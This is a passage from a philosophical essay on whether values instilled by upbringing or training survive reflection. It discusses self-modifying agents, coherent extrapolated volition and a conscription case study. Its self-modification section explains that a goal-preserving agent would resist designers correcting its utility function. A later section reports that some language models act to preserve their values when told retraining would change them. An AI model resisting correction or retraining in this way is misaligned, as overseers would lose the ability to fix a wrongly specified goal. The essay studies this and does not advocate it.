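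In all of these cases, the agent's old values give it a reason to adopt the new ones as a means to something else. The agent hasn't discovered that it used to care about the wrong thing.

Uncertainty about what one values is more like such a discovery. Imagine a gardening robot that wants to grow whichever fruit its owner prefers. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she prefers apples and a 40 per cent chance that she prefers pears. It will produce 10 pieces of the fruit she likes if it pursues the right one, and 2 if it pursues the wrong one. It can therefore expect 6.8 pieces (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2) if it pursues apples and 5.2 if it pursues pears. If it asks her first, it will get 10 either way, so it has a good reason to ask and to change its goal according to the answer. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building machines along these lines.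 A machine motivated to defer to human judgment could adopt the values and priors people would endorse on reflection instead of keeping the ones it started with.

However, the robot changes only its working goal. It never doubts that it should give its owner what she wants, and it would resist a pill that made it stop caring about her. A woman who is unsure whether family honour matters can examine the question in the same way if she is sure of something else, such as that honour matters only insofar as it makes people's lives better, but her upbringing may have taught her that too.

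People can also have desires they want to lose. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred explains that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but in fact he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If he had less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that murdering Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred. He thinks everyone would change some part of themselves if they could, so no actual human is as stable as Gandhi in the story.

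The test of self-modification is therefore less empty for people than for the apple-lover. A man who grew up despising foreigners may wish that he didn't, and if he would take a pill to stop, the contempt has failed by his own standards. But the wish to change can be inherited too. A girl whose family taught her that ambition is unbecoming in a woman may want very much to be a surgeon and be ashamed of wanting it. She might take a pill that removed the ambition, and then the value her family gave her would survive instead of the one she found for herself.

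### What an agent has to foresee

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent understands what changing itself would do. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when the argument holds. In their model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other chooses the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far. They compare three kinds of agent that differ in how they evaluate the future.

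A *hedonistic* agent scores later events by the utility function it will have when they happen. In their example, a program meant to win chess games discovers a bug that lets it replace its own utility function. It can install one that gives every situation the highest possible score, and then it no longer needs to win games. They prove that installing such a function is always an optimal choice for a hedonistic agent.

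An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it chooses later. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and could damage itself by accident.

A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its altered self would actually do. Written informally, it evaluates an action like this:

value of an action = expected value of (u(what happens next) + γ × value, by u, of what the altered agent does after that)

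u is the agent's present utility function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later results less weight. The formula uses the same u at every step, even for a future in which the agent no longer has it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent begins with the best policy by this measure, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. For example, a chess-playing agent may rewrite its code to run faster, but not in a way that makes it play worse.

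The apple-lover refused to change because it was realistic. An ignorant apple-lover would expect 10 apples whether it switched or not, so it might switch for no reason. A hedonistic one that foresaw its own behaviour would value the 10 pears as a pear-lover would, so it would find switching as good as staying. It would most like to become an agent delighted by everything.

People resemble all three agents at times. Cohen resembled the ignorant agent when he chose Oxford because Europe sounded exciting, without considering that the choice might settle what he would believe about the analytic/synthetic distinction. Someone who says she'll be happy with whichever life she gets used to is reasoning hedonistically. Even a person who tries to be realistic can't foresee very well what parenthood or a new country would make her care about. According to LessWrong, less capable machines may likewise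 not know which changes to themselves would preserve their goals. A person who has kept her values may therefore have done so by luck, or by avoiding every experience that might have changed them.

The theorem does little to justify a value that survives self-modification, even for someone with perfect foresight. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's success by its original utility function, and remark that it is "nearly tautological" for realistic agents to do well by that measure. They also recognize that the designers might have specified the original function wrongly. If the designers then tried to correct it, a realistic agent would resist them. An agent built to learn its values gradually might even stop itself from learning, if what it learned would replace its present utility function. The gardening robot avoids this problem because its fundamental goal stays the same while it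 learns what its owner likes.

### Keeping, endorsing and converging

When people say that a value has survived reflection, they can mean at least three different things:

- *Keeping*: someone who was able to give the value up would choose not to.
- *Endorsing*: she would still hold it if she knew more and had thought about it longer.
- *Converging*: people who started out with quite different values would come to hold it too.

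A value can pass one of these tests and fail another. The father who hits his son because he thinks it builds character might refuse a pill that would make him gentler, since he wants his son to have a good character. But he might stop wanting to hit his son if he learned that hitting children doesn't build character. His attitude survives the test of keeping only because he is mistaken about what hitting does.

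Knowing more may not remove a value that doesn't rest on a factual mistake. Street's coherent Caligula already knows everything relevant and still wants to torture people. The apple-lover and the pear-lover could both read every book about fruit and keep the same goals. If more knowledge changes neither one's goals, the difference between those goals still comes entirely from their starting points.

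Only convergence directly addresses the worry that people hold their values because of where they happened to be born. Suppose that, given enough information and time, people from Presbyterian, Catholic, Hindu and atheist homes all come to think it is wrong to humiliate a child. Then a Presbyterian who thinks so would have reached the same view if she had grown up Catholic. Her upbringing determined how she reached it, and perhaps how long that took.

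Convergence is also limited as evidence that a value is right. The people who converge are all human, so natural selection may have pushed them all the same way, and Street's worry would then apply to the value they share. How they came to agree also matters, since people brainwashed by Vavova's dictator would agree too. And a value that fails the test isn't necessarily worse for it, just as Ada's love of music was no worse for depending on a coin toss.

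### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to combine these tests is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what a very powerful AI should do. He starts by distinguishing what a person chooses from what she wants in a fuller sense, which he calls her volition. For example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to take box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

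Yudkowsky extends this from one missing fact to a person's whole outlook. The AI would work out what human beings would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were closer to the people we wish we were. It would also imagine us growing up further together, since a person who did all her thinking alone in a padded cell might turn out worse. It would act only where the resulting wishes agree and reinforce one another, and it would leave out any desire that a person wouldn't want counted, such as Fred's hatred of Steve.

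The proposal therefore includes all three tests: whether people would want to keep a desire, whether they would endorse it with more knowledge, and whether they would converge on it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates what would pass. Nearly everyone, after any amount of thought, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore protect them from the paperclip machine and let them choose their own pizza. People might well not agree on an inherited creed either. The AI would then conclude that it had no mandate to impose the creed on everyone, not that the creed was false.

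Arbital also asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the first to build such a machine. If they had given it their own values, it might have promoted glorious deaths in battle forever. They couldn't have told it to promote our values, because they didn't know what those would be. But they could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as learning a new fact, hearing more arguments or understanding themselves better. They could then have told the machine to follow changes like these. This is an appealing answer to the worry about upbringing, because a Greek who adopted it wouldn't have to know in advance which of the things he learned as a boy were wrong.

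Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. The greater these are, the less the AI should do, and it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant descendants would probably place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but it is no reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now.

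He was more cautious about people than about machines. He thought that a helpful friend shouldn't go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, because we are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering for their own good. He noted that society allows dangerous exceptions, including parents making decisions for their children. Parents have to guess what a child would want if she knew more, while also shaping what she will want.

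### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is attracted to the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of her would value, but he has also raised a serious objection to it. There are many ways to idealize someone, and they may give different results. One could find out what the apple-lover values by reading its code, but human beings have no such code, only desires, habits and principles that often conflict. An idealizing procedure has to turn these into a consistent set of values, so it can't just preserve values that are already there.

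Giving the person all the relevant facts won't determine the result. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no false statements or bad logic. His idealized self is an egoist who thinks the book enlightened him if the procedure includes reading it, and an altruist who thinks he avoided brainwashing if it doesn't. The order in which people learn things may also matter, since someone who read the Stoics before falling in love might end up with different values from someone who read them afterwards.

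A person could use her present attitudes to choose the procedure. But those attitudes may conflict, and they may be the ones she inherited. A man raised to respect his elders may trust a procedure in which he consults them at every step, while a woman raised to think for herself may prefer to reason alone. Each could then confirm the outlook that led them to choose their procedure.

She could instead choose the procedure that her idealized self would choose, but this is circular until she has said how to idealize herself. A procedure also isn't justified just because the person it produces approves of it. Brainwashing that made her care only about paperclips could also make her grateful for the brainwashing. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* makes a related criticism, listing reflective equilibrium among several ideas whose criteria for convergence are self-referential.

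Combining the wishes of many people raises the same difficulty. Nick Bostrom suggested a kind of parliament in which representatives of different views bargain with each other. In his original version, each had an equal chance of becoming dictator if they failed to agree. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this rule would let one cruel member demand almost anything. Suppose that one member in a hundred wants to create hell for everybody else, and that the others think hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven counts as 1 and an empty future as 0, failed talks are worth −0.01 to the others (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100), so they would do better to accept an empty future than to let the talks fail. Under a different rule for failed talks, the same hundred people with the same values would reach a different agreement.

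Yudkowsky could reply that many reasonable procedures might still agree on much. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible, and doubts that any plausible idealization of him would devote itself to eating bricks or torturing cats, even if his idealizations disagreed about much else. Such agreement would be enough to condemn some inherited values, such as a taste for cruelty, but it may not settle whether Marco or Luca is right about how much to favour a cousin.

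Carlsmith concludes that a person has to choose how much authority to give her possible selves. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealized self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. If certain experiences would make the friend cruel, that would be just one more fact about him, and he could decide what to do about it.

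This objection troubles antirealists most, because they can't test a procedure by whether it leads to the truth about value. Realists can say that some procedures lead to that truth and others don't. But, as Street argued, realists would have to test the procedures using values they already hold, so they may be no better able than antirealists to choose between them.

### Values acquired in training

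Any values large language models have come from training that people designed, so the models are a natural place to look for evidence. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) observed that problems of reflective stability were not obviously present in the models of the time. They suggested how such problems might arise in later models and named unstable preferences as one of two risk factors. Experimenters have since found that some models sometimes act in ways that would preserve their values when told that further training would change them. At most, this shows that a model, like the apple-lover, can pass the test of keeping its values.

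In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it hopes its Claude models will have. The company notes that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes that Claude's values can still be its own if they are a coherent expression of what Claude endorses. But Anthropic acknowledges that training on the constitution influences whether Claude endorses it, so the company doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the constitution is right.

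Agreement between models that different companies had trained towards different values would be better evidence, because the models would have converged from different starting points. They would still have learned from much of the same human writing, however, so their agreement would be only partly independent.

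## What to do with a conviction one was raised in

Someone who doubts a conviction has to examine it with the mind she already has, because she can't consult an idealized version of herself. Suppose Hanna grew up in a country where every eighteen-year-old spends a year in the army. She served, as her parents had, and she thinks conscription is just. In a neighbouring country with a volunteer army, most people regard conscription as a kind of forced labour. Hanna realizes that she would probably think so too if she had grown up there.

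Hanna could become less confident in the conviction, look into the question further, or change how she acts. She may have good reason for one of these and not for the others, though people often treat them as a single response.

### A reason to look further

Most philosophers who write about irrelevant influences ask whether learning of one should make a person give up her belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that such a discovery sometimes gives her a reason to investigate instead. In one of his examples, a researcher, Jane, spends two months in a library and concludes that Catherine the Great used to sing Homer's poems in the bath. She then hears that someone has replaced historical documents with forgeries in one of the city's eight hundred libraries.

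If every library is equally likely to be the one with the forgeries, the news should hardly affect Jane's confidence. Suppose she was 95 per cent confident and would drop to 50 per cent if she knew the forgeries were in her own library. The news should then lower her confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But it still gives her a good reason to phone the library, because the call is easy to make and the answer could change her mind. In Yarandi's story, the receptionist tells her that forgeries had replaced more than 90 per cent of the library's historical documents before she began her research, and Jane has to give up her belief.

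Yarandi calls a case "doomed" if the person should drop the belief straight away, as when she learns that a skilled hypnotist gave it to her. A case is "innocuous" if the influence is nothing to worry about. For example, a boy who learns how litmus paper works only because his father promised him a toy still knows that vinegar turns it red. In "gray" cases, the influence is worrying but isn't enough to make the person give up the belief. The category depends on how much the person knows about the influence, so Jane's case changed from gray to doomed when she made the call.

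Hanna's case is gray because she knows that her country favoured conscription but doesn't know how far this distorted her judgment. Yarandi describes a similar case. Silvia, a medical historian and the daughter of a prominent communist, finds documents showing that the Soviets contained an outbreak of plague. A friend who hasn't read them suggests that she finds them convincing because of her upbringing. Silvia could try to find out how biased she is, perhaps by taking psychological tests. She could also look for more documents, or show the ones she has to people with a different upbringing and see whether they draw the same conclusion.

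Yarandi thinks such inquiries are praiseworthy but never required by the standards of good reasoning alone. Jane becomes a more trustworthy source if she phones the library, but losing interest in Catherine the Great doesn't make her a less trustworthy one. Hanna's loss of interest is harder to excuse if she sits on a tribunal that sends people to prison for refusing to serve. Yarandi can allow for this because he accepts that practical considerations, such as a person's job, can create a duty to inquire, and Hanna's duty would come from what she does to other people.

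### Taking the conviction apart

Hanna's view that conscription is just depends on several claims, any of which could be wrong on its own. Some are factual, such as that her country couldn't attract enough volunteers to deter an invasion. Others are moral, such as that a state may demand a year of someone's life to keep everyone safe.

Separating these claims may lower her confidence before she has learned anything new. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident in each of two claims, the factual one about volunteers and the moral one about what a state may demand. If her view requires both, and neither bears on the other, she should be only 64 per cent confident that conscription is just (0.8 × 0.8). If she then finds good evidence that higher pay would attract enough volunteers, and her confidence in the factual claim falls to 30 per cent, her confidence in the whole view should fall to 24 per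 cent, even though she hasn't changed her mind about the moral claim.

Upbringing may also threaten moral judgments more than factual beliefs. Sher (2001), in *But I Could Be Wrong*, argues that moral judgments face a serious challenge because a different upbringing would have given us different ones and because people hold incompatible moral doctrines. He thinks the challenge to factual beliefs is much weaker, since thoughtful people seldom disagree about facts just because they weigh the same evidence differently. For example, members of a society that blames disease on spirits lack evidence that we have, so we can see why our background is better for judging what causes disease.

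But Sher makes an exception for questions like why poverty persists from one generation to the next. People do weigh the same evidence about this differently, and he thinks both sides should be diffident. Whether conscription prevents wars is probably a question of this kind. Countries with dangerous neighbours have more reason to conscript, so Hanna can't answer it just by checking whether countries with conscription fight more or fewer wars. She could more easily find out how many people joined up the last time the army raised its pay.

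She can also reason about the moral claims, for instance by applying them to other cases. She can ask whether a state that may demand a year in the army may also demand a year of fighting fires or nursing the old. Hanna might answer no, because enough people volunteer for that work. In that case, she objects less to volunteer armies than she had supposed, and her view depends heavily on the factual claim about recruitment.

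Hanna learned at school, by reciting it, that citizens owe their country a year of service. Learning it this way doesn't by itself discredit the belief. Sher observes that children learn history and arithmetic by rote without hearing reasons, yet their teachers chose that material because there are good reasons to accept it. Hanna can look for the reasons behind her own lesson by reading what legislators said when they introduced conscription. If they cited a threat that disappeared fifty years ago, her school may have kept teaching the duty after the reasons for it no longer applied.

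### A counterpart across the border

Ruth is as thoughtful as Hanna, but she grew up in the country with the volunteer army and thinks conscription is unjust. Before they treat this as a conflict between two upbringings, they should check that they are talking about conscription in the same country. If Hanna's country has a long border with a hostile power and Ruth's doesn't, conscription might be just in Hanna's and unjust in Ruth's, and they might both accept this.

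Hanna also knows what a year in the army is like, while Ruth has seen a volunteer army work. Each has information the other lacks because of where she grew up, but they can share it. If they still disagree afterwards, and can't point to anything else that one of them knows or does better, their upbringing is a more likely explanation for the disagreement.

Whether a view seems marginal depends on whose opinions one counts. Hanna has been counting people in her own country, and she may be tempted to ignore people like Ruth because hardly anyone there agrees with them. Sherman mentions a similar difficulty in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* about the philosopher Peter Singer's views on charity, which are much less popular with the general public than with academics. Someone who gives philosophers no special standing might therefore consider those views too marginal to take seriously.

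Hanna could instead claim to be better placed than Ruth to judge. But as Sherman points out, moral disagreements seldom concern a single claim. If Hanna says she better understands what citizens owe each other, Ruth will probably dispute that too, and each can then explain why her own intuitions are more trustworthy.

"Keep your view if your reasons are better than Ruth's" may correctly describe when Hanna's belief is justified, but it is a poor instruction, because her reasons may seem better to her even if they aren't. She needs advice that would help her even if she were the one who was wrong. She could look for a way of examining the question that would have led her to her present view if she had started with Ruth's. Hearing her grandfather's stories about the last war probably wouldn't have done so, but checking good figures on recruitment might have.

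Not every justified belief has to meet this condition. Someone who grew up in a sect that forbids questions might not have listened to any argument, however good, and that gives no one else a reason to doubt the argument. Hanna can still give more weight to evidence that would have persuaded her if she had been raised on the other side.

Axtell's *Well-Founded Belief and the Contingencies of Epistemic Location* (2019) likewise distinguishes assessing a belief from telling the believer what to do about it. Axtell assesses an inherited belief by how likely its method of formation was to lead people into error, and looks for signs of bias in how the believer holds it. One sign is explaining other people's beliefs by their upbringing while refusing to explain one's own in the same way. Hanna does this if she says that Ruth opposes conscription because Ruth has had a sheltered life, but that she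 herself supports it because she understands history.

Hanna's view and Ruth's might have different explanations, but Hanna would need evidence for the difference. Perhaps Ruth's schools never mentioned the war that led Hanna's country to introduce conscription. Without evidence like this, Hanna should explain both views in the same way. That doesn't tell her which view is right, because a person can be right about conscription and still explain her opponents' views unfairly.

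Axtell broadly agrees with the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne that we should hold some controversial beliefs less confidently and that we need better methods for judging biases. But he rejects any rule that everyone should lower their confidence in every controversial belief. He also rejects J. Adam Carter's version, under which people should often stop believing one side of a controversy but may still *suspect* that it is right. Even if Carter's rule is too general, suspecting without believing may suit Hanna if she finds that she can't answer Ruth's best arguments.

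Hanna should also ask which beliefs her upbringing favoured, because it gives her more reason to doubt those. Her school and parents pushed her towards supporting conscription. Her own service may have done so too, since people who have given up a year have a motive to think it was worthwhile. Ruth has a motive to think that nobody can owe a year of service, because she would rather not owe one herself.

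Unlike nearly everyone she knew as a child, Hanna doesn't think people who refuse to serve should go to prison. Her upbringing is unlikely to have pushed her towards that view, but that may not make it more trustworthy. She may simply dislike punishment by temperament, which would be an irrelevant influence too.

### Opponents and people who moved

People usually argue best for the views of their own community, as Cohen granted, so Hanna should read what people across the border have written against conscription and not rely on her old textbook's summary. But few people bother to argue for a view that nearly everyone around them shares. If Ruth's country once had conscription, the debates over abolishing it will probably contain stronger arguments than anything people there write now, because each side had to convince the other.

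If someone raised with a view on conscription reads only the opposing side for several months, her opinion may change simply because that side has become familiar, without any particular argument persuading her. She can guard against this by writing down which argument changed her mind and checking a month later whether it still seems good. If her old opinion returns as soon as she stops reading, and she can't say what was wrong with the arguments, neither change is much evidence about conscription.

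She can also talk to people who have lived in both countries. Suppose 100 people moved from her country to Ruth's, and 60 of them now oppose conscription. Another 100 moved the other way, and 30 of them now support it. People who have lived under both systems seem to turn against conscription twice as often as they turn in favour of it.

However, people don't emigrate at random, and some may have left Hanna's country to avoid the army. Suppose 40 of those who left already opposed conscription, 10 of those who arrived already supported it, and none of these 50 has changed their mind. Then 20 of the other 60 leavers changed their minds (33 per cent), compared with 20 of the other 90 arrivals (22 per cent), so most of the apparent difference disappears. Hanna would learn more from people who moved for an unrelated reason, such as a spouse's job.

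Even these people may only have adopted the opinions of their new neighbours. If movers in both directions do this equally often, their changes of mind are evidence of how strongly surroundings affect people, but little evidence about conscription. Hanna can learn most from people who can explain what changed their minds in terms she can check. For example, someone might have expected the volunteer army to be short of recruits and then found that it turned people away. It also helps if a person kept the new view after returning home to people who disliked it, though some people enjoy being in a minority.

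### How the search can mislead her

Yarandi describes both Silvia and Jane as looking for more evidence that *supports* their beliefs. If Hanna took this literally, she could look for a study favourable to conscription, find one, and feel reassured. But on a heavily studied subject, she could probably find one whether or not conscription works.

Suppose a woman who was raised to believe that conscription deters invasion looks for a study that supports her belief, and her chance of finding one is 95 per cent if the belief is true and 90 per cent if it is false. If she was 50 per cent confident beforehand, finding one should raise her confidence to only about 51 per cent. If she knows how she searched, she can't treat the study as though she had come across it by chance. She would learn more by deciding in advance which studies to read and what result would count against her belief, then counting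 every result.

Yarandi's advice to consult a neutral person is also harder to follow here. It is easy to find someone with no feelings about Soviet medicine, but most people grew up either with conscription or without it. Hanna may have to settle for asking people from both backgrounds and paying particular attention to those who disagree with the usual view where they live.

She could also overcorrect. Suppose 80 per cent of people in her country support conscription and 20 per cent do in Ruth's. If 30 out of every 100 people in each country switched from the majority view to the minority view to compensate for their upbringing, support would be 50 per cent in both, and opinions about conscription would no longer depend on where people grew up. But if the people who switched did so without considering the arguments, they would be no better than before at judging whether conscription is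 just. Some would have given up a view they had good reasons to hold, merely because they had learned it at home.

Finally, Hanna might move to Ruth's country to study and come to think, after three years, that conscription is barbaric. Her new friends influence her as her family once did, and if she had studied in a third country she might have reached a different view. She may feel that she has outgrown her upbringing and is now thinking for herself, but the change is an improvement only if she learned something in those three years that bears on conscription.

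### Acting while in doubt

Hanna may be less sure than she was, but she still has to vote next month on whether to keep conscription. According to Sher, people sometimes cite the contingency of moral beliefs, and disagreement about them, to support liberal policies of toleration, but have paid less attention to what these facts mean for an individual's own moral deliberation. If Hanna's judgment owes so much to her upbringing, it is hard to see why she should act on it rather than on Ruth's.

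One answer is that she has to act on some judgment. If she doesn't vote, she leaves the decision to others, most of whom also inherited their views. If she votes as Ruth would, she relies on a judgment that Ruth's upbringing shaped. So acting on her own best judgment doesn't by itself make her arrogant.

Hanna has to act on something, which is a reason not to be paralysed by doubt, but it doesn't make her judgment more likely to be correct. The same reasoning also permits a fanatic who has never listened to anyone to act on his view. Whether Hanna acts well therefore depends on how carefully she has examined her view and on what she risks if she is wrong.

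Doubt can also affect which policy she should choose, even if she still believes conscription is just. Suppose her tribunal can either imprison people who refuse to serve or give them a year of civilian work, and she values the outcomes as follows.

| What the tribunal orders | If conscription is just | If conscription is unjust |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | 10 | −30 |
| Civilian work | 8 | −5 |

If she were certain that conscription is just, she would choose prison. If she is 80 per cent confident, the expected value is 2 for prison (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) and 5.4 for civilian work (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 5). Prison is the better choice only if she is more than about 93 per cent confident. So if thinking about her upbringing has lowered her confidence from 95 to 80 per cent, she should stop sending people to prison, although she still thinks they ought to serve.

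The values in the table are moral judgments too, and Hanna may have inherited them. She can ask Ruth what numbers Ruth would use. People who disagree about conscription may well agree that imprisoning someone unjustly is much worse than letting a shirker work in a hospital, and Hanna would then be relying on a judgment that both upbringings support. They may find it harder to agree about the burden on everyone else. If the army needs a fixed number of soldiers, someone else has to serve in place of each person it excuses, and may be just as unwilling.
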